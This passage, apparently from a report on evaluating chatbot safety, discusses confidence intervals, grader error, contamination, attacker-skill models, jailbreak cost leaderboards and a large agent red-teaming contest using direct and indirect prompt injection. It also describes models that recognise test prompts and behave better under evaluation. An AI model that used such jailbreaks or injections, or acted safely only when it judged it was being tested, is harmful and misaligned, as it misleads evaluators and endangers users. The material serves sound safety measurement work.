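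The rule also requires independent tests, and the prompts in a suite are often related. Suppose a team produces 1,000 prompts by writing 50 and rewording each of them 20 times. If a chatbot always treats the different wordings alike, the team has in effect run only 50 tests, however many rewordings it adds. A perfect score is then consistent with a failure rate as high as 6%, rather than 0.3%.

None of these intervals accounts for grading mistakes. MLCommons is an industry group that runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* attributes the benchmark's "substantial uncertainty" to the choice of prompts, errors by the grading models, and chatbots that give different answers to the same prompt.

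### When the grader is wrong

If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 10 of every 1,000 answers are harmful. A grader that catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 3% of safe ones will catch nine of those 10 and also flag about 30 of the 990 safe answers. The reported failure rate is then 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flagged answers are safe.

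Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If the true rate is *p*, the grader catches a share *c* of harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, then

reported rate = *c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

False alarms matter more as chatbots improve, because more of the answers are safe. If a developer cuts the true rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 0.1%, the rate the same grader reports falls only from 3.9% to 3.1%, so a tenfold improvement would look minor. Even a chatbot that gave no unsafe answers would score 3%.

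A tester who knows the grader's error rates can solve the formula for *p* and recover the true 1%. But the answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the tester believed that the grader flagged 2% of safe answers instead of 3%, the corrected rate would be 2.1%. With 4%, it would be below zero. To estimate a 3% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 4,500 safe answers, several times the size of most suites.

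Knight and colleagues checked their panel against human judgments on the public prompts. When the panel found harm, people agreed 92% of the time, and the panel caught 94% of the harm that people found. Overall agreement was 89%. If these three figures describe the same set of decisions, people found harm in about 77% of cases, and the panel wrongly found harm in about 27% of the other cases.

The panel's false-alarm rate can't be 27% on every chatbot, because a grader with that rate would report a risk of at least 27 for any model, and the lowest score on the leaderboard is 8.24. The measured rate is probably high because the human judgments came from the period when red-teamers were developing the prompts, so many of the answers were borderline. Flat refusals are much easier to grade. Error rates measured on one set of answers are therefore a poor guide to error rates on another, and a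 leaderboard should report them separately for each model.

Some graders do worse on particular models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Another study found that measured attack success changed with the length of the answers, possibly because the grader made different errors on long ones. Graders may also favour answers from their own model. Combining graders from three companies, as FORTRESS does, should reduce the effect of that preference, but it won't remove mistakes that all three share.

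### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for two attack success rates to be comparable. The first, which they call *conceptual coherence*, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. To check this, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the prompts represent, and what the attacker can do. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each rate is a good estimate of its underlying probability. This requires prompts that belong to the population and a grader whose errors don't distort the comparison.

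Two results may not be comparable even if both are called HarmBench scores. The original evaluation disguised each harmful request using 16 attack methods, while HELM Safety makes the same requests directly and uses a different grader. A chatbot that refuses plain requests but complies with disguised ones could do well on HELM's version and badly on the original. For the same reason, comparing a result on FORTRESS-AA with one on Scale's own leaderboard requires checking that the prompts, settings and grading match. The Safety Index, for instance, counts refusals, while Scale's rubrics would give a good score to a vague answer that neither refuses nor helps.

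Comparisons within the FORTRESS leaderboard come much closer to meeting the first condition. Every model gets single messages, and the same panel grades the answers. In the original paper, though, reasoning models ran with slightly more randomness than the others. The second condition is harder to confirm without the panel's error rates for each model.

The Safety Index compares closed models that have filters with open models that don't. This comparison is coherent, and so meets the first condition, if the claim is about what an attacker could get from each model, but not if it is about which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

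The first condition also covers the attacker's budget, including the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the accompanying code, and that testers usually can't fix an unfair comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed records. They recommend defining the target precisely before testing, checking that answering the prompts would be harmful, and reporting the grader's accuracy for each model and attack method. These recommendations apply to red-teaming that aims to measure something, since one convincing example is enough to show that a failure is possible.

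### Saturated tests

HELM Safety was an attempt to run the same tests on every developer's models. Kaiyom and colleagues had found that published safety results were patchy. Their table of leading models and five benchmarks shows full, current results for only 17 model-benchmark pairs, about one in seven. They also cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used on leading models by March 2024.

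HELM Safety filled the gaps, but most of its tests have since become saturated, meaning that so many models score near the maximum that the tests no longer separate them well. The Stanford lab AIMS marks HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and Anthropic Red Team as saturated, based on results from 81 models. Stewart and colleagues, who also studied 81 models, judged that HarmBench still separates models well, so the verdict depends partly on the threshold used for saturation.

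SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests, too few to statistically distinguish a chatbot that passes 99 from one that passes 97. The last few failures may also be grader errors. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, a perfectly safe chatbot would pass 97% of the prompts on average. Rankings among chatbots with scores this high therefore mostly reflect luck and grader error.

A saturated test is still useful. If a new chatbot fails 20 of the 100 blunt requests, something has gone badly wrong, and a buyer would want to know. Passing them is weak evidence of safety, because the chatbot may still fail in ways the test doesn't check.

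FORTRESS isn't saturated yet. By September 2026, its leaderboard had 57 models, with risk scores from 8.24 to 74.39. The lowest score was the same as in 2025, although Scale had added 11 models since then. The choice of models may explain some of this lack of progress.

### Published prompts in training data

Once a suite is public, developers may train new models on its prompts. This *contamination* can be accidental, when a developer collects text from the web, or deliberate, when a developer trains a model to refuse the prompts. The red-teamers for Scale's older suite had practised most on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and Scale warned that these models might have been trained on past attacks. It added that the results could also be biased against these models, because the red-teamers knew their weaknesses best. Scale retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

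Training a chatbot to refuse a published prompt makes it safer against that prompt, but not necessarily equally safe against others. Suppose a suite has 500 public and 510 private prompts, and a chatbot fails on 20% of each set. The developer trains it on the public prompts until it fails on none of them, while its failure rate on the private prompts stays at 20%. The combined failure rate falls to about 10%, which makes the risk appear to have halved. A test using only the public prompts would give a failure rate of zero.

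Artificial Analysis (2026) has acted on this problem in its capability ranking, the Intelligence Index. In the new version, announced in October 2026, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. The company also removed public and saturated questions from one of the tests. The lead of the best closed model over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. This could mean that open models had benefited more from public questions, but the company also replaced or revised several tests, and the new ones may be harder for open models.

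Five weeks later, the company launched its Safety Index with four tests that it describes as public. Contamination is at least as much of a concern with these tests. A developer who trains a chatbot on leaked attack prompts may not learn about its remaining weaknesses until somebody exploits them, whereas users see the mistakes of a chatbot trained on leaked exam questions every day.

### New harms and new models

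A suite also ages because evaluators' ideas of harm change. Scale's older suite covered topics such as hate speech and conspiracy theories, while FORTRESS concentrates on national security. The Safety Index adds hacking, and Artificial Analysis wants to cover later risks such as malicious tool calls, in which a chatbot acts through other software. A chatbot that did very well on the 2024 prompts might never have been tested on the requests that worry a buyer in 2026.

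Some grades also age because they compare a chatbot with its contemporaries. A good AILuminate grade means the chatbot seems no riskier than a reference group of models available at the time, and MLCommons stresses that it doesn't mean "risk free". If the reference group improves, an old grade becomes less impressive even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Old attacks can still work on newer models. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models by developing attacks against each generation and replaying them on the others. How well an attack transferred depended on the generation, and Gemma 3 regressed on safety. The evidence for that regression is moderate (*p* = 0.030, with three repetitions of the search). Knight and colleagues saw something similar among larger models, with GPT-4.1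 scoring worse than the older GPT-4o in most categories. Rerunning an old suite on each new model is an easy way to catch such regressions, although a pass does not prove that the model is safe.

### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot may treat a test prompt differently from a real request even if it never saw that prompt in training. Prompts written by the same small team tend to resemble one another, and real requests rarely look designed to trick a chatbot. A chatbot trained on many such prompts may learn to refuse whatever looks like a red-team exercise.

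Suppose a chatbot would give harmful answers to 10% of adversarial requests from real users, but recognises 60% of a suite's prompts as tests and refuses all of those. Its measured failure rate would be 4%. Adding more prompts in the same style would narrow the confidence interval around 4% without bringing the estimate closer to 10%. Knight and colleagues don't mention test recognition among the limitations of FORTRESS, so its scores come without an estimate of this effect.

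A tester can detect contamination by comparing a chatbot's scores on the published prompts with its scores on unpublished prompts in the same style. A chatbot that recognises the style would do equally well on both. To detect recognition, the tester would have to compare its scores on the suite with its scores on requests that look as though ordinary users wrote them.

Arena's operators cite the risk of contamination as a reason for live voting. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so a model also has no familiar set of test questions to recognise. This is a good argument against relying on a public suite for years, but a weaker one for votes, because some of Arena's prompts recur and developers can train on them. Fresh prompts also don't help much if few of them are dangerous and voters mark down refusals. The makers of fixed suites can deal with ageing and still have a grader judge harm.

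### Keeping a suite useful

Keeping some prompts private is the simplest remedy, and Scale does this with about half of FORTRESS. This protection is incomplete because testing a closed model means sending the prompts to its developer's servers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a jailbreak study had counted questions about dating apps as harmful, which they could discover only because the prompts were public.

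It is also unclear how Scale uses its private prompts. The leaderboard's text mentions both public and private prompts, but according to a caption in a 2025 copy from Scale AI, the scores come from the public set only. The over-refusal scores support the text, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.07% isn't possible with 500 prompts, where every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, but 213 refusals out of 1,011 rounds to that figure. However, the margins of error on the risk scores support the caption. The leaderboard gives a 95% margin of 2.34 points for a model with a risk score of 12.96, while 1,010 independent prompts would give at most about 2.1.

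All 13 models whose risk scores appear in both the paper's text and the leaderboard's table did better on the leaderboard, by 1 to 5 points. The paper used only public prompts, so the private ones may be slightly easier. Contamination, or training on the published prompts, can't explain the gap, because the researchers tested these models before releasing the prompts, and contamination would make the public set look easier. Scale could use these older models as a baseline for detecting contamination. If newer models did unusually well on the public half compared with the private half, contamination would be the most likely explanation.

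Replacing the prompts regularly helps limit both contamination and saturation, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. If a chatbot fails on 12% of the 2025 prompts and its successor fails on 8% of the 2026 prompts, the successor may be safer or the new prompts may be easier. To find out, testers would have to run the old chatbot on the new prompts, which is impossible once its developer has withdrawn it. Keeping some private prompts from year to year would give testers a shared set for comparison, but those prompts could eventually leak.

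Paired controls, like the harmless counterparts in FORTRESS, catch a chatbot that refuses everything on a sensitive topic. They are less effective at catching one that recognizes adversarial prompts by their style. The counterparts tend to be straightforward questions about history or science, while the adversarial prompts contain red-teamers' tricks, so a chatbot could score well on both without judging whether a request is dangerous.

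A stricter control would keep the elaborate style and replace the dangerous goal with a harmless one. For the bookshop chatbot, a tester might take a devious attempt to learn the murderer's name and rewrite it to ask, just as deviously, for the number of pages. If the chatbot refuses that too, it is reacting to the style. The tester could also ask for the murderer's name in the plain, slightly careless way that customers do. A chatbot that answers this question after refusing the devious version has learned to pass the test but not to keep the secret.

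## How attacker skill changes the result

The attacks in a fixed suite stay at the skill level they had when the suite was written. Real attackers range from beginners to professionals, and they keep learning. Two chatbots can therefore swap places in a safety ranking when different people attack them, even if neither chatbot has changed.

### Skill against resistance

A simple model treats an attack as a contest, much as a Bradley–Terry rating treats a vote. Give the attacker a skill *s* and the chatbot a resistance *r*. The chance that one attempt breaks the guardrails is

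P(break) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (*s* − *r*))).

An attacker whose skill equals the chatbot's resistance succeeds half the time. The number *k* sets how much additional skill raises the attacker's chance of success. If *k* is the same for every chatbot, the chatbot with the highest resistance is the safest against every attacker, so a buyer needs only one ranking.

Suppose the bookshop is choosing between two chatbots. Chatbot A has a filter that blocks the murderer's name. Beginners hardly ever get past it, but anyone who understands the filter gets past it nearly every time, so *k* is high. Chatbot B has no filter and relies on patchy training. Beginners sometimes succeed by luck, and experts succeed only moderately more often, so *k* is low.

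| Attacker's skill | Chatbot A (*k* = 2, *r* = 3) | Chatbot B (*k* = 0.5, *r* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (novice) | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 (expert) | 98% | 62% |

The two failure curves cross at a skill of about 2.7, where both chatbots fail 34% of the time. Novices would call A much safer, but experts would call B safer. If the shop faces both novices and experts, A has the lower overall failure rate as long as experts make fewer than about 31% of the attempts.

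That share can change quickly, because novices can copy a working method once an expert posts it online. A's failure rate against novices could then rise from 2% towards 98%. A buyer who worries about shared jailbreaks should care about the expert row even if few experts visit the shop.

Some evidence suggests that real rankings cross like this. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The difference between a model's two success rates ranged from −35 percentage points for Nova Lite to +55 for Gemini 3 Pro. Changing the style of attack therefore shifted the gap between those two models by 90 points, which almost certainly reversed their order. Persistence isn't the same as skill, and Cisco sells AI security products, but a buyer choosing between the two on single-message results alone would have picked the one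 more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

### What each method does with skill

Arena's voters show little skill as attackers. Few of their prompts are dangerous, and most voters never try a second approach. If their votes are evidence about guardrails at all, they are evidence about the top row of the table.

RedTeam Arena, the forbidden-word game, estimated a skill score for every player. But its formula gives every model the same *k*, so it can't represent curves that cross. If chatbots A and B had entered the game, their ratings would have depended on whether they mostly faced novices or experts.

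A fixed suite tests a chatbot against only one level of attacker skill. FORTRESS, for example, consists of single-message prompts that reflect what its red-teamers had learned by the spring of 2025. Running it again in 2027 would measure how well a chatbot resists a good attacker from 2025 who gets one try and never learns from a refusal.

### Attackers whose skill can be measured

A person's skill at jailbreaking is hard to quantify, so Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as the attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They trained 22 open models not to refuse, so that the models would carry out attacks. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets ranging from a very small Llama model to OpenAI's o3.

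Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to 50 HarmBench requests using four automated methods, most of which revise the attack after seeing the target's reply. Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 tries worked, and kept only the best method's result. Both rules favor the attacker, so the rates shouldn't be compared with single-try rates.

To measure skill, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, both as fractions, the *capability gap* is

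gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

The median of the lines they fitted to the targets predicts the attack success rate (ASR):

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

This is the skill model again, with exam scores standing in for the attacker's skill and the target's resistance. The best attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. The line predicts that this attacker would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scored 40%, 31% against a target that matched its own score, and 5% against a target that scored 85%.

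Success also depended on how well the attacker chose among its own attempts. The methods include a second model that scores the target's replies and gives the attacker feedback. In a test with two of the attackers, a more capable scorer raised success when only the top-scored attempt counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 counted, since the attacker then had little need to identify the best one.

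Better attackers tended to do especially well on the exam's psychology, health and philosophy questions, more so than on its science questions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, though they acknowledge that a correlation with exam results doesn't prove this.

### Is it capability or safety work?

The targets' exam scores predict their resistance well (an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect), but only after leaving out four early Llama models that were far harder to break than their scores implied. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and Panfilov and colleagues think one of the Llama 3 models was trained against attacks. These exceptions matter to a buyer because the developers' safety work could outweigh a large disadvantage in capability.

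Davies found a much weaker relationship, with capability scores explaining only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The two results are probably compatible, because Panfilov and colleagues compared models that could barely pass the exam with some of the best available. Human experts usually test leading models, which differ less in capability and more in how much work went into their guardrails. A hospital also chooses among leading models, so the most capable one may not be the best protected.

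The study's forecast about people is its weakest part. Panfilov and colleagues gave human red-teamers an assumed exam score of 89.8% and predicted that they would succeed less and less as models improve. But people reuse tricks across tasks, which these automated methods mostly don't, and a model trained to jailbreak could be much more skilled than its exam score suggests. The leading closed models also outscored every attacker in the study, so the line's prediction for an attacker more capable than one of them is an extrapolation.

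### Random and expert attacks on the same models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the same four models at two levels of human skill. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 from the same collection, choosing combinations that tend to work.

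Running every attack on every harmful request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. In each of five domains, an attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of them.

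The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. One attack can be universal in several domains, so adding up the domain counts would count some attacks more than once. Timm and colleagues counted each attack once in the headline totals if it was universal in at least one domain. Dividing these totals by the number of attacks tried therefore gives the share of attacks that met that standard.

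| Model | Plain requests that drew a harmful answer (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column of plain requests shows the results for an attacker with no skill, who repeats each harmful request up to ten times without a jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol tie on that test, with one harmful answer each out of 360. They would have looked equally safe on a fixed suite of blunt questions, but an attacker with a collection of public techniques would find them very different.

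FAR.AI describes the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, which understates it a little because the expert built half as many attacks. The expert's success rate per attack was 12 times the random attacker's on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. On Grok, a random attacker would need to try about 16 attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak, while the expert would need one or two.

The curves don't seem to cross here. Expert guidance multiplied the odds that an attack was universal by about 50 on Grok and 47 on Gemini, and the skill model predicts equal multipliers if both chatbots have the same *k*. The match is partly luck, since there were only 18 successes. But Timm and colleagues also found that the expert tended to do best where the random search did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of these two chatbots and the five domains.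 A cheap random search would therefore have given a buyer the right order for these two chatbots.

One person built all the expert attacks, and another expert might have found different weaknesses. The attacks were also *static*, meaning nobody revised them after seeing how a model responded, and the scripted follow-up messages were the same for every model. The leaderboard is therefore also a fixed suite, with attacks at two skill levels. An expert who could adjust to each model's replies would presumably have done better.

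### A grader that misses jailbreaks

The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks because the automated graders miss some successful attacks. Timm and colleagues had people check 600 answers and found that the graders had flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those rates held everywhere, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

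In biology the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. These misses may partly explain why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. They can't be the whole reason, because ten of the expert's attacks counted as universal in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Filters are another likely explanation, since all four services blocked at least 80% of plain biological requests before the model could answer.

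The graders missed about a quarter of the jailbreaks on both Grok and Gemini, so the misses shouldn't affect the comparison between those two much. The miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown, because human reviewers checked 200 answers from the two companies' older models and, after a second review, found no real jailbreaks.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

There is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. FAR.AI proposes using money as a common scale. Its headline figure is the amount the random search spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figure is $58 for Grok 4.5, which implies total spending of about $3,700, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies about $5,000.

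An attack's cost is easier to understand than its success rate, and it accounts for the number of attempts. It also shows that a low success rate can still leave a model with little protection. Anyone who can run the search can afford $278, even though the success rate is only 1.8%.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of stopping at the first. Roughly,

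cost = price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts needed to test each attack.

This cost estimate assumes that the attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. The remaining attacks get a full test on about a hundred requests. The estimate also adjusts for attacks that are minor variations of one another. It is $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini, excluding biology. Knowing when to drop an attack is part of an attacker's skill, and an attacker who gave every attack the full test would pay about five to eleven times as much.

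The choice of method changes the order of the domains as well as the amounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists hacking as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24. In the stop-at-the-first estimate, hacking costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains with any universal jailbreak. The order of the models stays the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the costs are better for ranking models than for setting a budget. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working across every domain tested, but the full report counts attacks that are universal in at least one domain, and there were none in biology.

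Price per attempt is an odd component of a safety measure. If a developer doubled its model's price, the cost of a jailbreak would double with no change to the guardrails. The figures also leave out the attacker's time. A beginner without FAR.AI's toolkit might spend far more than $58 worth of effort on Grok, while an expert might need only a few cents' worth of attempts.

### When the search finds nothing

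Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.3% of random attacks could still be universal jailbreaks on either model. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same rule. If 0.3% of attacks worked, a random search would need about 333 attacks on average to find one that did, at an estimated cost of $14,200. This is a lower limit on the average cost, but a lucky attacker could pay less. At that success rate, someone who gave up after spending a tenth of the money would have nearly a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

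The same $14,200 figure appears for Claude, GPT, and the biology results of Grok and Gemini, although their developers don't all charge the same prices. It seems to be a common limit set by the size of the experiment, so it isn't evidence that Claude and GPT are equally well protected, or that either is exactly 245 times harder to break than Grok.

A chatbot with no universal jailbreaks can still give harmful answers. An attack that worked on 60% of the requests in a domain wouldn't count as universal, and neither would one that worked on a single request. A reusable attack is more dangerous because people can share it, but an attacker who cares about only one request just needs an attack that works on that request.

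The leaderboard's biggest gap is its lack of adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because searching separately against each model would have been too expensive. They write that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the best-protected models, while adaptive ones can be particularly effective there. Static attacks therefore reveal least about the models that score zero. Davies's team had broken every system it had tried by December 2025, before either of these models came out. That doesn't prove that these two would be broken too, but the leaderboard can't rule it out.

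### Two thousand people attack 22 models

Running adaptive attacks at scale takes a lot of people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025 on Gray Swan's competition platform, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents, which are chatbots that can use tools such as a shopping site or a patient database. The organisers built 44 scenarios and ran them on 22 models without telling participants which model they faced.

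In one scenario the agent was a medical clerk, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's records. They could attack directly, by talking to the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in something it would read, like a web page or an email. They saw at once whether an attack had worked, so they could revise it and try again. An automated grader made the first decision, and human experts settled appeals.

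Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and at least once in every scenario. Indirect attacks worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, so the kind of access an attacker has can matter as much as skill.

A headline "success rate" for this contest could mean any of three figures. Attackers succeeded in 3.3% of attempts, or about one in 30. Because a session can include several attempts, a higher share of sessions, 12.7%, included a success. Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* gave the rate as one violation in 25 chats.

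Attackers' skill also changed during the contest. The organisers added o3 late, after participants had been practising for weeks, and warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. o3 would probably have looked safer if it had entered on the first day.

### Would 100 attempts always succeed?

The attempts weren't independent, so a 3.3% success rate doesn't mean that anybody who tries 100 times will almost certainly get through. If they had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have been about 97%.

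The 3.3% is an average over experts and beginners, and over easy and hard targets. In an extreme case, a tenth of the participants would succeed on 33% of their attempts and everyone else would always fail. The average would still be 3.3%, but a randomly chosen participant would have only a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, because nine in ten participants would never succeed. Any fixed difference in skill or difficulty lowers the true chance of a success in 100 attempts below 97%, though usually by much less than in this example.

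An attacker who learns why the first 20 attempts failed may have a much better chance on the 21st. Attackers also reuse what works. Zou and colleagues describe one attack template that, with each scenario's goal inserted, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. The 60,000 successes therefore include many near-copies, and the prizes for collecting the most successes encouraged copying.

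We can't tell which effect is stronger without data on each participant. A hospital asking about one malicious visitor shouldn't rely on the 97%. It doesn't need the formula to judge whether anyone in a large, motivated crowd would get through, because the participants averaged about 900 attempts each and broke every model in every scenario.

### From a contest to a benchmark

Zou argues that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security because their tasks are set in advance and their attacks don't adapt. He was presenting Gray Swan's own platform, but the contest's results support him. Because a contest is slow and expensive to repeat, Zou and colleagues turned the best attacks into a fixed suite, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

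The researchers ran the successful attacks through a stricter automated grader, then selected up to five for each pair of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. The 19 models they tested failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios when each scenario had a single attack, and most failed in nearly all of them when each had ten.

The rates are this high because the suite includes only attacks that had already beaten at least one model, whereas about 97% of the attempts in the contest had failed. The benchmark tests whether a model resists proven attacks, but it doesn't measure how often a typical attacker would succeed.

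Choosing attacks that beat certain models could also be unfair to those models, but the quota of five attacks per model and scenario prevents the worst of this. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the quota allows at most 4,840 attacks, so nearly every pair must have filled it, and each model accounts for about a 22nd of the suite. If a model failed on 80% of the attacks chosen for beating it and on 30% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be about 32%, only two points higher than if none of the attacks had been chosen for beating it.

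Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so the bias is larger when a developer enters several models in the contest. If a developer entered five, and attacks that beat one of them worked on the others half the time, each would fail on about 36% of the suite. An equally well-protected model from a company that hadn't taken part would fail on 30%.

Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were more likely to work on others, so a suite made up mostly of attacks that had beaten weak models would be easier to pass.

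Models released after the contest have the clearest advantage because the suite contains no attacks chosen for beating them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini weren't in the contest, yet they still proved vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. But the advantage should grow as new models differ more from those of early 2025. Zou and colleagues plan to keep the leaderboard private and refresh it with attacks from later contests. That keeps the suite difficult, but comparing an old model fairly with a new one would need a contest that includes both.

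## Whether the methods agree about the same models

Votes, fixed suites and attack contests can all rank the same chatbots. If they all measure safety, their rankings should be similar, and comparing the rankings is an easy way to check.

### Agreement as a test

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that two measures of the same property should agree with each other, which they called *convergent validity*, and agree less with measures of other properties, which they called *discriminant validity*. When two measures of chatbot safety agree, the main alternative explanation is that both reflect general capability, because new models tend to get better at many things at once.

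Suppose the bookshop ranks a large number of chatbots by customers' votes, then by how rarely they give away the murderer. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.64, which looks like good evidence that votes track spoiler safety. But suppose each ranking also has a correlation of 0.8 with scores on a general exam. The *partial correlation* is the agreement that remains after allowing for the exam. With votes as A, spoilers as B and the exam as C, it is

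(*r*_AB − *r*_AC × *r*_BC) / √((1 − *r*_AC²) × (1 − *r*_BC²)).

Since 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64, the numerator is zero. Votes and spoiler safety correlate only because clever chatbots do well at both, so among equally clever chatbots the votes don't help predict spoiler safety. If each correlation with the exam were 0.3 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.60, and the shop could learn something about spoiler safety from the votes.

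In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues applied the discriminant half of this test to safety benchmarks. They combined each model's results on capability tests into one score, then compared many models and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

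A high correlation with capability isn't always a fault in the measure, though. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable chatbot may be better at spotting a trick. If so, adjusting for capability removes some real protection from the comparison. A hospital that only wants the chatbot with fewer failures has no reason to care whether the protection comes from capability or from safety work. The distinction matters more when the hospital is choosing among equally capable models, or when a regulator wants to know whether a developer's safety work achieved anything.

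Leading models can rank differently on capability and safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Gemini 3 Pro led nearly all general capability benchmarks in late 2025 but trailed other leading systems on safety. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and came first on safety. This comparison covers only two models on one organisation's dashboard, so it doesn't show how often the two rankings differ.

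### Is there one property to agree about?

Two good measures could disagree simply because safety consists of several properties. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to scheming. Its factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scores that could explain many observed ones, found a general alignment factor that accounted for a substantial part of the differences between models. The paper compares this to the general factor in human intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others.

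If that factor is real, a model that behaves well on one safety test should usually behave well on others. But on a smaller scale, Stewart and colleagues found that a single score poorly predicted which HarmBench requests a model would refuse. Both findings could be true, because models might differ in how well they behave overall and still have different weaknesses on particular kinds of request.

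The general factor could also come from bias in the grading. An AI grader scored the scenarios, and if it gave higher scores to a certain tone, models with that tone would do better on all 37 behaviours. The study checked the grader against human judges, which helps rule out this bias unless the judges shared it. The factor might also reflect capability, which an analysis of alignment behaviours alone can't distinguish from alignment.

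### Too few models in common

A direct test would compare the Arena text ratings, Artificial Analysis Safety Index scores and FAR.AI results of the same model versions. FAR.AI's launch results cover only four models, so at most four versions could have all three measurements, which is too few for a meaningful rank correlation.

Even perfect agreement on these four models could be due to chance. In FAR.AI's results, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first, Gemini 3.1 Pro came third, and Grok 4.5 came last. Arena's ratings would agree perfectly if they had the same models third and last, with the top two in either order. Two of the 24 possible orders meet that condition, so an unrelated ranking would have a 1 in 12 chance of matching.

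Even with twenty matching versions, a correlation of 0.6 between two safety measures would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.8. Showing that the measures agree more with each other than with capability would generally take more than twenty models. Artificial Analysis lists 56 models for its index and charts their scores against its own measure of intelligence. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has tested 54 models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. If most of the models are in both sets, someone could run the comparison properly.

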